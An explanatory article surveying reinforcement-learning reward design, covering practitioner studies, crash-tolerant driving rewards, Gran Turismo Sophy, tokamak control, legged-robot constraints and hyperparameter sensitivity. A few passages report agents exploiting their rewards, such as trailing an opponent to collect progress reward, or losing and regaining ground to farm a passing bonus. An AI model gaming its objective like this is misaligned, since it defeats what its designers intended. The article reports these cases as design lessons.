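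On the other hand, the task was far easier than most real ones. Participants knew the metric, had only four numbers to choose and could have copied the metric into the reward. A robot arm's designer may have eight terms to weigh and no metric to copy. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of finished systems with wrong rewards, but good evidence that trained people often reason wrongly about what a reward will do.

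Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested a related skill in a later study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They showed 11 practitioners a domain expert's ranking of 12 episodes of Hungry Thirsty and asked them to choose, from each pair of rewards, the one that better reflected the expert's preferences. The researchers counted a choice as correct if that reward also trained the better agents. Participants were correct 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than a coin toss. The researchers had chosen pairs that would tempt people to rank states, so randomly selected pairs might have been easier.

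In other rounds, participants also received a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking. If the reward and the expert order $P$ pairs the same way and $Q$ pairs the opposite way, with no ties, the score is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. With the score, participants chose correctly 93% of the time, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so the score revealed much of the answer.

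The second study used a harder task and a real person's preferences. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. Participants watched 15 pairs of clips and saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Each time they changed the weights, they also saw each clip's new return. Six of them also saw the agreement score.

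When the researchers trained agents on the final rewards, the agents landed on the pad in an average of 20% of attempts for participants without the score and 63% for participants with it. The standard error for the five participants without the score was also 20 percentage points, which is only possible if about one of their rewards nearly always worked and the other four almost never did. That is a poor result after about 50 adjustments each, although participants couldn't train an agent during the session, which is how designers normally catch mistakes. The score helped, but participants who had it still made 44 adjustments on average, and a comparison of six people with five is too small to show precisely how much it helped.

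These studies come from a small group of researchers. The two later studies and the main survey of published rewards each share at least one author with Booth and colleagues' paper.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) surveys rewards that researchers had time to refine. It covers 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive a car, about two-thirds of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues and the rest from respected venues more focused on autonomous driving. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, writing to their authors for missing information, and proposed eight checks that a designer can apply to any reward. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

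1. Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and thought two more arguably did.
2. Wrong preferences: the reward ranks one outcome above another when practically everyone would do the opposite.
3. Wrong risk tolerance: the reward favours a gamble that people would refuse.
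4. Loopholes: trained agents show a bad habit that the reward encourages. The survey found no blatant case, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them.
5. Missing outcomes: the reward ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort. All ten rewards failed this check, although Knox and colleagues call their own list of what matters subjective.
6. Redundant terms: two terms measure the same thing. A penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both count the damage to the car.
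7. Trial and error: designers adjusted the reward until the agent performed well. All eight teams that described their process had done this. (Booth and colleagues cite this result as covering every paper in the survey.)
8. Incomplete description: only one of the ten papers fully stated the reward, the discount factor, the termination rule and the length of a time step.

The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking and penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes and steering at all. Each describes what good driving usually looks like but has obvious exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

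For the check on preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave a reward of 1 for every metre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes gets about 501 and the parked car gets 0. In Knox and colleagues' account of the formula, total collision damage subtracts 0.00002, as much as the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

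The agent still has a reason to avoid crashing, because a collision ends the episode and the car forgoes the reward for the other 500 metres. A completed trip earns about 1,003. But the reward implies that a trip certain to end in a crash is better than not setting out.

### How many crashes does a reward allow?

The two remaining rewards prefer parking to a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked what risk of a crash they would accept. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The reward is indifferent between setting out and staying parked when

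$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where each $G$ is the return for that outcome. Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at that point:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

In their made-up example, a crash is worth −10, parking −5 and success 10. Compared with parking, a crash loses 5 and a success gains 15, so the reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes. If a trip is one kilometre long and crashes happen halfway through, that threshold is one crash every 0.83 kilometres.

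One of the two real rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car which doesn't move runs out of time after 20 seconds. The returns are then 0.8 for success, −1 for staying put and −10.1 for a crash halfway, which gives

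$$\frac{-1+10.1}{0.8+1} \approx 5.06$$

So about five successful crossings make up for one crash. Each crossing covers about 20 metres, so the reward allows a crash roughly every 110 metres. The other reward, from the LeTS-Drive system, allows one every 1.02 kilometres. That is the lowest crash rate allowed by any of the nine rewards, but it is still about 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

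Their estimate for that driver is therefore about one crash every 2,000 kilometres. To set the same standard with the intersection reward, a designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000, because 2,000 kilometres is 100,000 crossings and each crossing is worth 1.8 more than staying put. Few people would guess a number that large by asking how bad a crash feels compared with a successful crossing.

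The comparison with human drivers is harsh, because their crash rates include many quiet roads and an intersection is one of the most dangerous places to drive. Knox and colleagues also had to guess some distances and speeds, and they ignored discounting, which nearly all the papers used. But these choices can't explain a gap this large. Applying the paper's discount factor of 0.99 to the intersection example only raises the result from 110 to about 145 metres per crash.

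A better defence is that these were research prototypes, mostly in simulators, and one was a car-racing video game. Nobody was proposing to put the trained policies on public roads. The low crash penalty may also have been deliberate, because an untrained agent that faces a penalty of 180,000 will soon learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues accept this, and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They think the low penalty should be a temporary training aid, and that the written task should still state the true one. Otherwise, a better learning algorithm would pursue the wrong trade-off more effectively.

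### Keeping the true reward separate

Booth and colleagues similarly conclude from their study that designers should define the reward twice. The first version defines the task and is used to evaluate the finished policy. The second helps the agent learn, and the designer can tune it like any other hyperparameter. Knox and colleagues add that trial and error is fine for the second version, but acceptable for the first only when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is.

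The division would have helped in Hungry Thirsty, where the true reward was obvious, but in driving someone first has to write the true reward. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway would get the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though passengers would much prefer the second. Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms need no arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation already valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020, but many other outcomes, such as a frightened passenger, have no agreed price.

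### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the 2017 proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turns the written reward into evidence by means of a formula. It assumes that designers tend to keep rewards that work well in training. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that would express the true aim, and $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ a list of how much of each feature (distance on grass, say) an agent trained on $\tilde w$ encounters in the training environment. The probability that the designer would write $\tilde w$ is then

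$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)$$

where $\beta$ expresses how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true aim, given what the designer wrote.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer never thinks about it. An ordinary agent that later meets lava treats it as harmless. An agent using the paper's method infers that the designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous. If it plans for the worst plausible case, it goes around the lava.

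Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because many rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. At least 11 of the 30 participants wrote a reward that was valid for neighbouring corners but not for opposite ones. But five wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, which violates the assumption that the reward produces good behaviour where the designer tested it. The method also makes an agent cautious without identifying the right action. Caution works when there is a safe default, such as avoiding lava, but a hungry agent far from its food may not have one.

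### From objectives to weights

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) try to replace trial and error with a fixed procedure that people without training in reinforcement learning could follow. The designer starts by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways of saving time, so the designer replaces them with "minimise time". The designer then finds a way to measure each remaining objective, such as trip duration in seconds.

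The next step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a graph of which variables cause which and gives each variable a weight, such as how hard it is to measure. A variable is covered if the designer selects it or if all its causes are covered. Finding the selection that covers every variable with the lowest total weight is equivalent to a standard problem about cutting a network in two, which computers can solve quickly.

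Finally, the procedure sets the weights by asking a person to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Suppose the only terms are time and money, and a minute is worth between 0 and 1 dollar. The first question might be whether the person would pay 5 dollars to save ten minutes. Either answer halves the range, and after ten questions the range is about a tenth of a cent wide. With more terms, each answer rules out some of the possible combinations of weights. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, and only slowly with the precision required.

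This would address the habit of ranking states, because people compare whole outcomes and never have to guess what a reward per step will add up to. But it relies on two strong assumptions, that the reward is a weighted sum and that somebody knows the causal graph. The measurements can also fail to capture the outcome they stand for. In Shi and Knox's example, peak acceleration or jerk stands in for collisions, but a car that hits a pedestrian at low speed may hardly jolt.

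They count it as an advantage that the answers can never contradict each other, since every question concerns weights that are still possible. But a mistaken answer therefore rules out the true weights for good, and no later contradiction will reveal the mistake. The paper contains theory and algorithms but no experiment, so it remains unknown whether designers who follow the procedure would write better rewards than the participants who wrote theirs by trial and error.

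## How much design work lies behind systems that succeed?

Nobody knows how many hours of design work lie behind most successful systems. Papers describe the reward that finally worked and the computers that trained the policy, but they seldom record how many people worked on the design or for how long. For walking robots, *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to giving an estimate. It says that tuning the reward often takes several months, but not how many people that involves or where the figure comes from. For most systems, readers have to infer the effort from clues such as the number of reward terms, the failed attempts a paper mentions and the length of a training run.

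### Shaping the rest of the environment

Much of the design work also lies outside the reward terms. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, argue that the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on many different robot tasks is the need to shape environments by hand. A single algorithm, PPO, produced the best results on walking robots, robot hands and racing drones. Practitioners often leave its settings unchanged and adapt the environment to each task instead.

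In their account, a designer first models the robot and its surroundings in a simulator, then modifies this environment to make learning easier, trains a policy, watches it and goes back to modify the environment again. The modifications cover five areas:

- Actions: without shaping, the policy would directly set the torque of each motor. Designers often let it choose target positions for the joints instead, and a conventional controller works out the torques.
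- Observations: the unshaped version is the simulator's entire state. Designers pick out the useful variables and rescale them.
- Reward: the unshaped version is the true objective.
- Starting states and goals: varied starts make a policy more robust, but placing a four-legged robot at random on rough ground usually leaves its feet inside the terrain. Engineers therefore let it walk off a small flat patch. To teach a humanoid to get up, they drop it from a height.
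- Termination: the unshaped version has only a time limit. Designers usually also end the episode when the robot falls or drops its object.

Park and colleagues tested how much this matters on three simulated robots from a standard benchmark. They removed one kind of shaping at a time, retrained the policy, and scored it in an environment with no shaping. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

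| Shaping removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | – | −2,516 |

Fourteen of the 17 removals lowered the score, and three raised it. Two of those gains were tiny, but the hand did more than three times as well when it trained on a single goal, perhaps because the test also used only one. For the humanoid, the shaped reward mattered much less than the actions, the observations or early termination.

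The parts of an environment also interact. Park and colleagues ran a search that switched one part at a time between its shaped and unshaped version, keeping whichever change helped most. In all three environments, such a search can get stuck on a poor combination that it could escape only by changing two to four parts at once. A search using the language model GPT-4 had similar trouble with Anymal. It roughly matched the human design when it wrote only the reward or only the observations, but when it had to write both, it scored 0.196 against the human design's 0.973.

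These experiments show that shaping has a large effect on the result, but Park and colleagues did not measure whether it takes up most of a designer's time. The benchmark's creators had also shaped its environments to let standard algorithms do reasonably well on them, so it is not surprising that PPO works there with its default settings.

### A reward for racing

Gran Turismo Sophy is an agent that Sony trained to race cars in a realistic PlayStation game. In October 2021, four copies of it beat a team of four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe its reward as a hand-tuned weighted sum, with eight terms:

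| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Pays for each metre gained along the track, but nothing while the car is off course |
| Off-course penalty | Grows with speed and time spent off course |
| Wall penalty | Grows with the square of speed and with time spent touching the wall |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Charges for sliding |
| Passing bonus | Pays for ground gained on nearby opponents and charges for ground lost |
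| Any-collision penalty | Charges a fixed amount, whoever is at fault |
| Rear-end penalty | Grows with the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Charges extra for collisions that the agent probably caused |

The reward has eight terms: one for speed, three for car control, one for overtaking and three for racing etiquette. Sarthe, the fastest track, used the unsporting-collision penalty but not the tyre-slip penalty, and the other two tracks did the reverse, so each track had seven weights. The designers also had to choose other numbers. The passing bonus, for example, counts only opponents up to 20 metres behind the agent or 40 metres ahead, and the off-course penalty doubles in two difficult sections of Sarthe.

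Many of the terms were added because simpler rewards failed. An early draft quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File* reported that an agent did not learn to complete the track when trained with the obvious reward for a race, a small fixed penalty for every step until the finish. Rewarding progress fixed that, but an agent behind a fast opponent then learned to follow it and collect the reward without risking a collision. The passing bonus gave the agent a reason to overtake. The bonus also penalizes losing ground, because otherwise the agent could earn it repeatedly by dropping back and passing again.

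Racing etiquette was harder to capture in a reward. Race stewards judge who caused a collision, so Wurman and colleagues tried several penalties that depended on blame. The more precisely they modelled blame, the more aggressively the agents drove, and stewards and test drivers rejected these agents. The final penalty applies to every collision, regardless of fault. At Sarthe, raising this penalty made the agent drive timidly, so they added the eighth term. They also tried many variations of the reward for the crowded start there before using a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres.

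The agent had lost its first team race, in July 2021, by 86 points to 70. It was timid around other cars, once slowing down and moving over to let a human pass, and it started badly. Before the rematch, Wurman and colleagues made small changes to the reward and the observations, enlarged the network and gave the agent better opponents to train against. According to their reply to the reviewers, they addressed the agent's specific weaknesses mainly by changing the situations it practised in. Much of the redesign was therefore environment shaping, which a list of reward terms doesn't include.

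One reviewer objected that human expertise had gone into almost everything, including the observations, the reward, the opponents and the choice of final policy. Wurman and colleagues replied that sportsmanship has no precise definition, and that AI systems that must respect social norms will need this kind of human involvement. That is a good defence of the collision penalties, but it doesn't explain the wall and tyre-slip penalties, which they added to help the agent learn.

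### A reward for controlling plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma for nuclear fusion research. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator and then ran them on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. Each policy sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

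The reward terms differ between experiments because each plasma configuration has its own objectives. Some terms describe the task, such as the plasma's current, its position and its outline, which the designers specify as 32 points. Other terms and termination rules enforce operating limits or keep the policy away from conditions that the simulator models poorly. A few address hardware quirks. For example, the power supplies can get stuck when the current in a coil changes direction, so Degrave and colleagues marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the policy learned to apply a higher voltage when reversing a current.

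The program converts each error into a quality score between 0 and 1, then combines the scores, for example with a weighted geometric mean, which favours improving whatever is currently worst. If two equally weighted objectives score 0.9 and 0.1, their geometric mean is 0.3. Raising the lower score by 0.1 increases the mean by 0.12, while raising the higher one by the same amount increases it by less than 0.02. An ordinary average would increase equally in both cases. Finally, the program scales the reward so that one second of perfect control earns 100, and gives a large negative reward if the policy breaks a limit that ends the episode.

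Degrave and colleagues report making only minor adjustments to the reward between most experiments. To hold two separate plasmas in the machine at once, they changed the simulated starting state and wrote a reward for keeping both in place while their currents rose. They expected this to take a great deal of engineering with conventional controllers. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce design work overall, although they don't record how many rewards they tried. They also needed an accurate simulator, with delays and noise fitted to data from the real machine.

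### A reward for walking

Kim and colleagues built a conventional twelve-term reward for Raibo, a four-legged robot, following two earlier controllers. Only one term covers the task, moving at the commanded speed and turning rate. Five protect the hardware by discouraging unwanted body contact, high joint velocities and accelerations, high torques and jerky actions. The other six are about style: how long the feet stay in the air, how much they slip, how high they rise, how far the joints move from their normal positions, how much the hips move, and whether the body moves in uncommanded directions. Five earlier controllers they list for comparison used rewards with 6 to 14 terms.

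Researchers tuned the reward weights for the legged robot Raibo, then used them on a simulated Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. They changed only the torque weight, using a formula that accounts for mass. Anymal C followed commands poorly and moved its joints far from their normal positions. The same reward terms had very different sizes on the two robots, and the penalty that had kept Raibo's posture normal was too small to do so for Anymal C. A designer who uses this kind of reward may therefore have to repeat much of the tuning for every new robot.

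### Why weights take so long to tune

Suppose a reward has ten terms and the designer wants to try three values for each weight. That makes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, and at an hour per training run, trying them all takes nearly seven years. In principle, only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best, so the designer could fix one weight, but the search would still take more than two years.

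An hour per run is optimistic. Kim and colleagues needed about 24 hours for the main stage of training on one desktop computer, so a search over all twelve weights would take more than 1,400 years. Each Gran Turismo experiment used 10 to 20 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days. By the end of the project, the team had more than 1,000 PlayStations, enough to run about 50 of the larger experiments at once. Even at that capacity, trying three values for each of the seven weights on one track would have taken roughly 10 to 17 months.

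Of course, nobody tunes weights this way. If the terms didn't interact, a designer could change one weight at a time and finish in 21 runs: one to start with and two more for each term. But terms do interact, as a worked example by Kim and colleagues shows. They started with a simulated robot that earned reward for moving forward and for using little torque. It touched the ground with its body, slid its feet and did not trot as they wanted. Fixing these problems with three penalties took nine rounds of training:

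1. Rounds 1 to 3: they tried weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 on body contact, and only the last eliminated it.
2. Rounds 4 to 7: they tried the same three weights on slipping. The highest worked but lowered the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so they went back to 1,000.
3. Rounds 8 and 9: a weight of 100 on the gait did almost nothing. A weight of 10,000 produced a trot, but slipping was now somewhat worse than before they added this penalty.

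A designer who had tried only 0.5, 1 and 2 for each weight would have missed every value that worked.

If no metric captures what the designer wants, a person also has to watch and judge each policy. At one minute each, the 59,049 combinations would take about 980 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work.

### What this implies about working time

A published reward usually has fewer terms than the designers tried, because papers rarely list the ones they dropped. Training time roughly limits how many times a team can revise a reward after seeing the results. The two Gran Turismo races were 111 days apart and the policies for the rematch took 12 days to train, so the team had time for at most nine such runs in succession, although it could run many experiments in parallel. If a walking robot takes a day to train, three months of tuning would allow about 90 successive runs.

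None of this converts directly into person-hours, because designers can do other things while a policy trains. Author lists don't show how much work went into the reward either. The Gran Turismo paper has 27 authors and credits 18 of them with leading or taking part in the research and development, but it doesn't separate work on the reward from work on the learning algorithm or the software. In their reply to the reviewers, Wurman and colleagues say that they also chose many algorithm settings by trial and error, but studied variations of the observations and the reward most thoroughly.

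### Measuring the reward on a real machine

A simulator can calculate any reward term exactly, but a real machine has to measure it. Sometimes this is easy, as with the electrical signal that showed when a USB plug was in. It is much harder for walking, because a robot's own sensors don't directly measure how high its feet are above the ground or how slippery the ground is. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a first policy in simulation that had this information, then trained a second policy to imitate it using only the robot's sensors. When they tested Raibo outdoors, they could check its joint angles, velocities and torques directly, but not its foot clearance. Training on the real robot with all twelve terms would probably require extra sensors or an external tracking system.

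Nobody can directly measure the shape of a plasma. The policy used readings from 34 wire loops and 38 magnetic probes around the plasma in TCV, along with measurements of the coil currents. A separate program can work out the plasma's outline from such readings, typically to within about a centimetre of what cameras show. Because Degrave and colleagues trained in simulation, they needed this program only to set up the starting conditions and check the results afterwards.

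Some things a reward depends on can't be read from a sensor. Gran Turismo reports every collision to the agent but not who was to blame, which is why that part of the reward took so many attempts. Park and colleagues point out that training on real hardware also needs people to keep the robot safe, reset it and check that it isn't exploiting the reward. Simulation avoids most of this work, but someone has to build the simulator.

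### Replacing penalties with constraints

Most of the twelve walking terms describe limits, such as how fast a joint may turn. Kim and colleagues propose stating them as limits instead of turning them into penalties. The agent then maximises its return $J(\pi)$ subject to

$$J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \quad \text{for every constraint } k$$

where $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the discounted total of some cost under policy $\pi$, and $d_k$ is its limit. Some constraints limit how often something bad happens. For instance, on average no more than 2.5% of the joints may be outside their permitted range. Others limit an average quantity, such as the speed at which feet slide while touching the ground.

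To train the policy, their program maximises

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithm is nearly flat while a cost is well below its limit, and falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches that limit. The constant $t$, which is 100 for every robot, controls how suddenly it falls. An untrained policy breaks many of the limits, which leaves the logarithm undefined. The program therefore temporarily sets each broken limit slightly above the policy's current cost, and tightens it as the policy improves.

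This left three reward terms, for following commands, saving torque and moving smoothly, plus eleven constraints. In the worked example, three constraints solved the three problems in three rounds instead of nine. That comparison probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat, because the same people did both versions and began with weights thousands of times too small, when an experienced designer might have started closer to the right values.

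Kim and colleagues then trained controllers for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms, and tested two of the four-legged ones on real hardware. They say they tuned only one reward coefficient. Between robots, the torque weight was the only coefficient they needed to adjust, but they also changed several constraints. For example, they gave smaller robots a lower limit for foot clearance, and they set the range of Atlas's hip joints by hand after watching videos of it online.

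These numbers are much easier to choose than weights because they have physical units. A designer who wants the feet to rise at least 7 centimetres can write that down, and the program can read the motors' limits from the robot's description file. The same idea might help with self-driving cars, since a designer could state an acceptable crash rate instead of working out that it requires a penalty of 180,000. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies constraints to Bolt, another two-legged robot.

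The remaining reward still has to be designed and tuned. Raibo's average error in following commands was at first 0.498 with constraints, compared with 0.359 with the twelve-term reward. Kim and colleagues reduced the constrained error to 0.367 by replacing the squared error in the command-following term with an exponential formula and retuning two of the three weights. With the same weights, the error on Anymal C was 0.547.

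## Why do hyperparameters and network architecture need retuning?

Besides the reward weights, a designer has to choose settings for the learning algorithm. Settings that suit one task often fail on another.

| Setting | What it controls | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far each update moves the network | Learning takes too long | One update can ruin a good policy |
| Discount factor | How much later rewards count | The agent ignores distant goals | Estimates of the return become noisy and settle slowly |
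| Exploration | How random the actions are | The agent sticks with the first thing that works | The agent never commits to good behaviour |
| Batch size | How many recorded steps each update averages over | Updates are noisy | Each update costs more computing |
| Network size | How complicated a policy can be | The network can't represent a good policy | Training may become unstable unless other settings change too |

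The designer also decides on normalisation, which rescales observations or rewards to a standard range. Without it, a network might receive joint angles of 0.1 alongside forces of 500.

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compares the published settings of two standard algorithms, Rainbow for Atari video games and TD3 for simulated robots. Both use a discount factor of 0.99, but TD3's learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's. Rainbow starts with 20,000 random steps and TD3 with 1,000.

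### Why supervised learning is more forgiving

In supervised learning, a network learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers. If one update makes an image classifier worse, later updates can repair the damage using the same photographs. A reinforcement learning agent instead collects its own examples. If an overly large update teaches the robot arm to avoid the socket, its next thousand attempts may contain nothing about insertion, leaving it little experience with which to correct the mistake.

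The targets the network learns from change during training as well. In Q-learning, the target for each estimate includes another of the network's own estimates, so every update shifts the targets for later updates, and errors can reinforce each other. Many algorithms limit this by calculating the targets with an older copy of the network, but then someone has to choose how often to refresh the copy. Rainbow refreshes it every 8,000 steps, while TD3 gradually blends in the new weights at a rate equivalent to refreshing every 200. PPO also keeps training stable by limiting the size of each update, which adds another setting, the clip range.

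### Seeds, networks and code

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. They changed only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the other random choices in a run. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Some split of ten runs will always look lopsided, but *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the papers Henderson's team had reviewed used five seeds or fewer. A designer who tries each reward once or twice could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better reward.

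Henderson and colleagues also varied the network size. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO scored 2,790 with two layers of 64 units but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. By a standard measure, each update to the larger network changed the policy about 34 times as much, so the larger network probably needed a lower learning rate or a tighter clip range. The same enlargement raised the score of another algorithm, DDPG, on HalfCheetah from 4,198 to 5,579. Scores also depended on the code used, as three published implementations of TRPO with the same settings scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

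Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, traced much of PPO's advantage over TRPO to such differences in code. They found nine details in the standard PPO program that its original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate during training. They then tested both algorithms with and without these details:

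| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The details improved both algorithms on all three robots, by 9% to 76%. Switching from TRPO to PPO usually made less difference, and on Humanoid, TRPO did better than PPO when both had the same details.

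Two of the nine details change the reward itself. The code divides rewards by the typical spread of recent returns and caps their size, usually at 5 or 10. A designer who sets a collision penalty of 180,000 may therefore be training on a much smaller one without knowing it.

Popular implementations now include most of these details by default, but *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) still attributes much of an algorithm's performance to its settings rather than its mathematics. One of its examples is SimPLe, whose developers reported that it beat Rainbow on Atari games when training data was limited. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly and found that it performed much better than SimPLe.

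### The best reward depends on the settings

These studies varied the algorithm and kept the reward fixed. Booth and colleagues varied both, in computational experiments on Hungry Thirsty, the grid with food and water. They gave each of the reward's four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1, and left out rewards under which the agent would obviously just keep drinking. For each of the remaining 5,196 rewards, they trained ten Q-learning agents and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. They then repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates, and compared how the rewards ranked.

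Their measure, Kendall's rank correlation, works like the agreement score in the Lunar Lander study, but it compares pairs of rewards instead of pairs of clips. Ignoring ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means that the rankings agree on $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs, so at 0 they agree on half, as expected by chance.

| Rankings compared | Rewards | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
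| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
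| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

Knowing which of two rewards performs better at a discount factor of 0.99 barely helps predict which will perform better at 0.8. For example, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] produced about 6 steps without hunger per episode at 0.99, but 47 at 0.8. The size of the returns may explain this. An agent that earns −1 at every step has a return of −100 at 0.99 and −5 at 0.8. Q-values usually start near zero, so at 0.99 they have much further to fall before the differences between actions become clear.

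Booth and colleagues compared the algorithms on 107 rewards, because training neural networks on all 5,196 would have taken too long. Participants in their study had written these 107, and all were valid at least in the easy layouts. One of them, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], scored 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with DDQN and 107 with A2C. That is about 46 steps per episode with DDQN and one step every 47 episodes with A2C. They had picked this reward because its gap was so large, and such extremes usually shrink on a second test. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

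The correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each score averages only ten runs, and noise pushes rank correlations towards zero. A discount factor of 0.5 is also unusually low, since it makes a meal nine steps away worth only 0.2% of its value. And the correlations include the order of thousands of mediocre rewards, while a designer cares about the best ones. But the best reward also changed with the settings. Booth and colleagues compared the best reward for each discount factor or learning rate with the top three from another, and it did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. Among the algorithms, only PPO and A2C shared a best reward, which was [0, 0, 1, 1], the task metric that nearly every participant had tried to improve on.

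The reward and the settings therefore have to be tuned together. If $\lambda$ stands for all the settings and $A_\lambda$ for training with them, the designer's problem becomes

$$(R^*, \lambda^*) = \arg\max_{R,\,\lambda} F(A_\lambda(R))$$

A designer who perfects the reward before tuning the settings may miss the best combination. Booth and colleagues point out that most automated methods work in this order. Searching over both together takes more training, though. With ten rewards and ten configurations, trying every combination takes 100 training runs, compared with 20 for testing the rewards first and then the configurations.

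### Can a program do the tuning?

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied 7 to 11 settings for each of three algorithms on simple control problems, mazes and simulated robots. Almost every setting mattered, and the worst value performed within the normal variation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two settings usually had the largest effect, but which ones differed between tasks. With PPO, the learning rate mattered most for one simple control problem and the clip range for another, so a designer can't learn from one task which settings are safe to ignore on the next.

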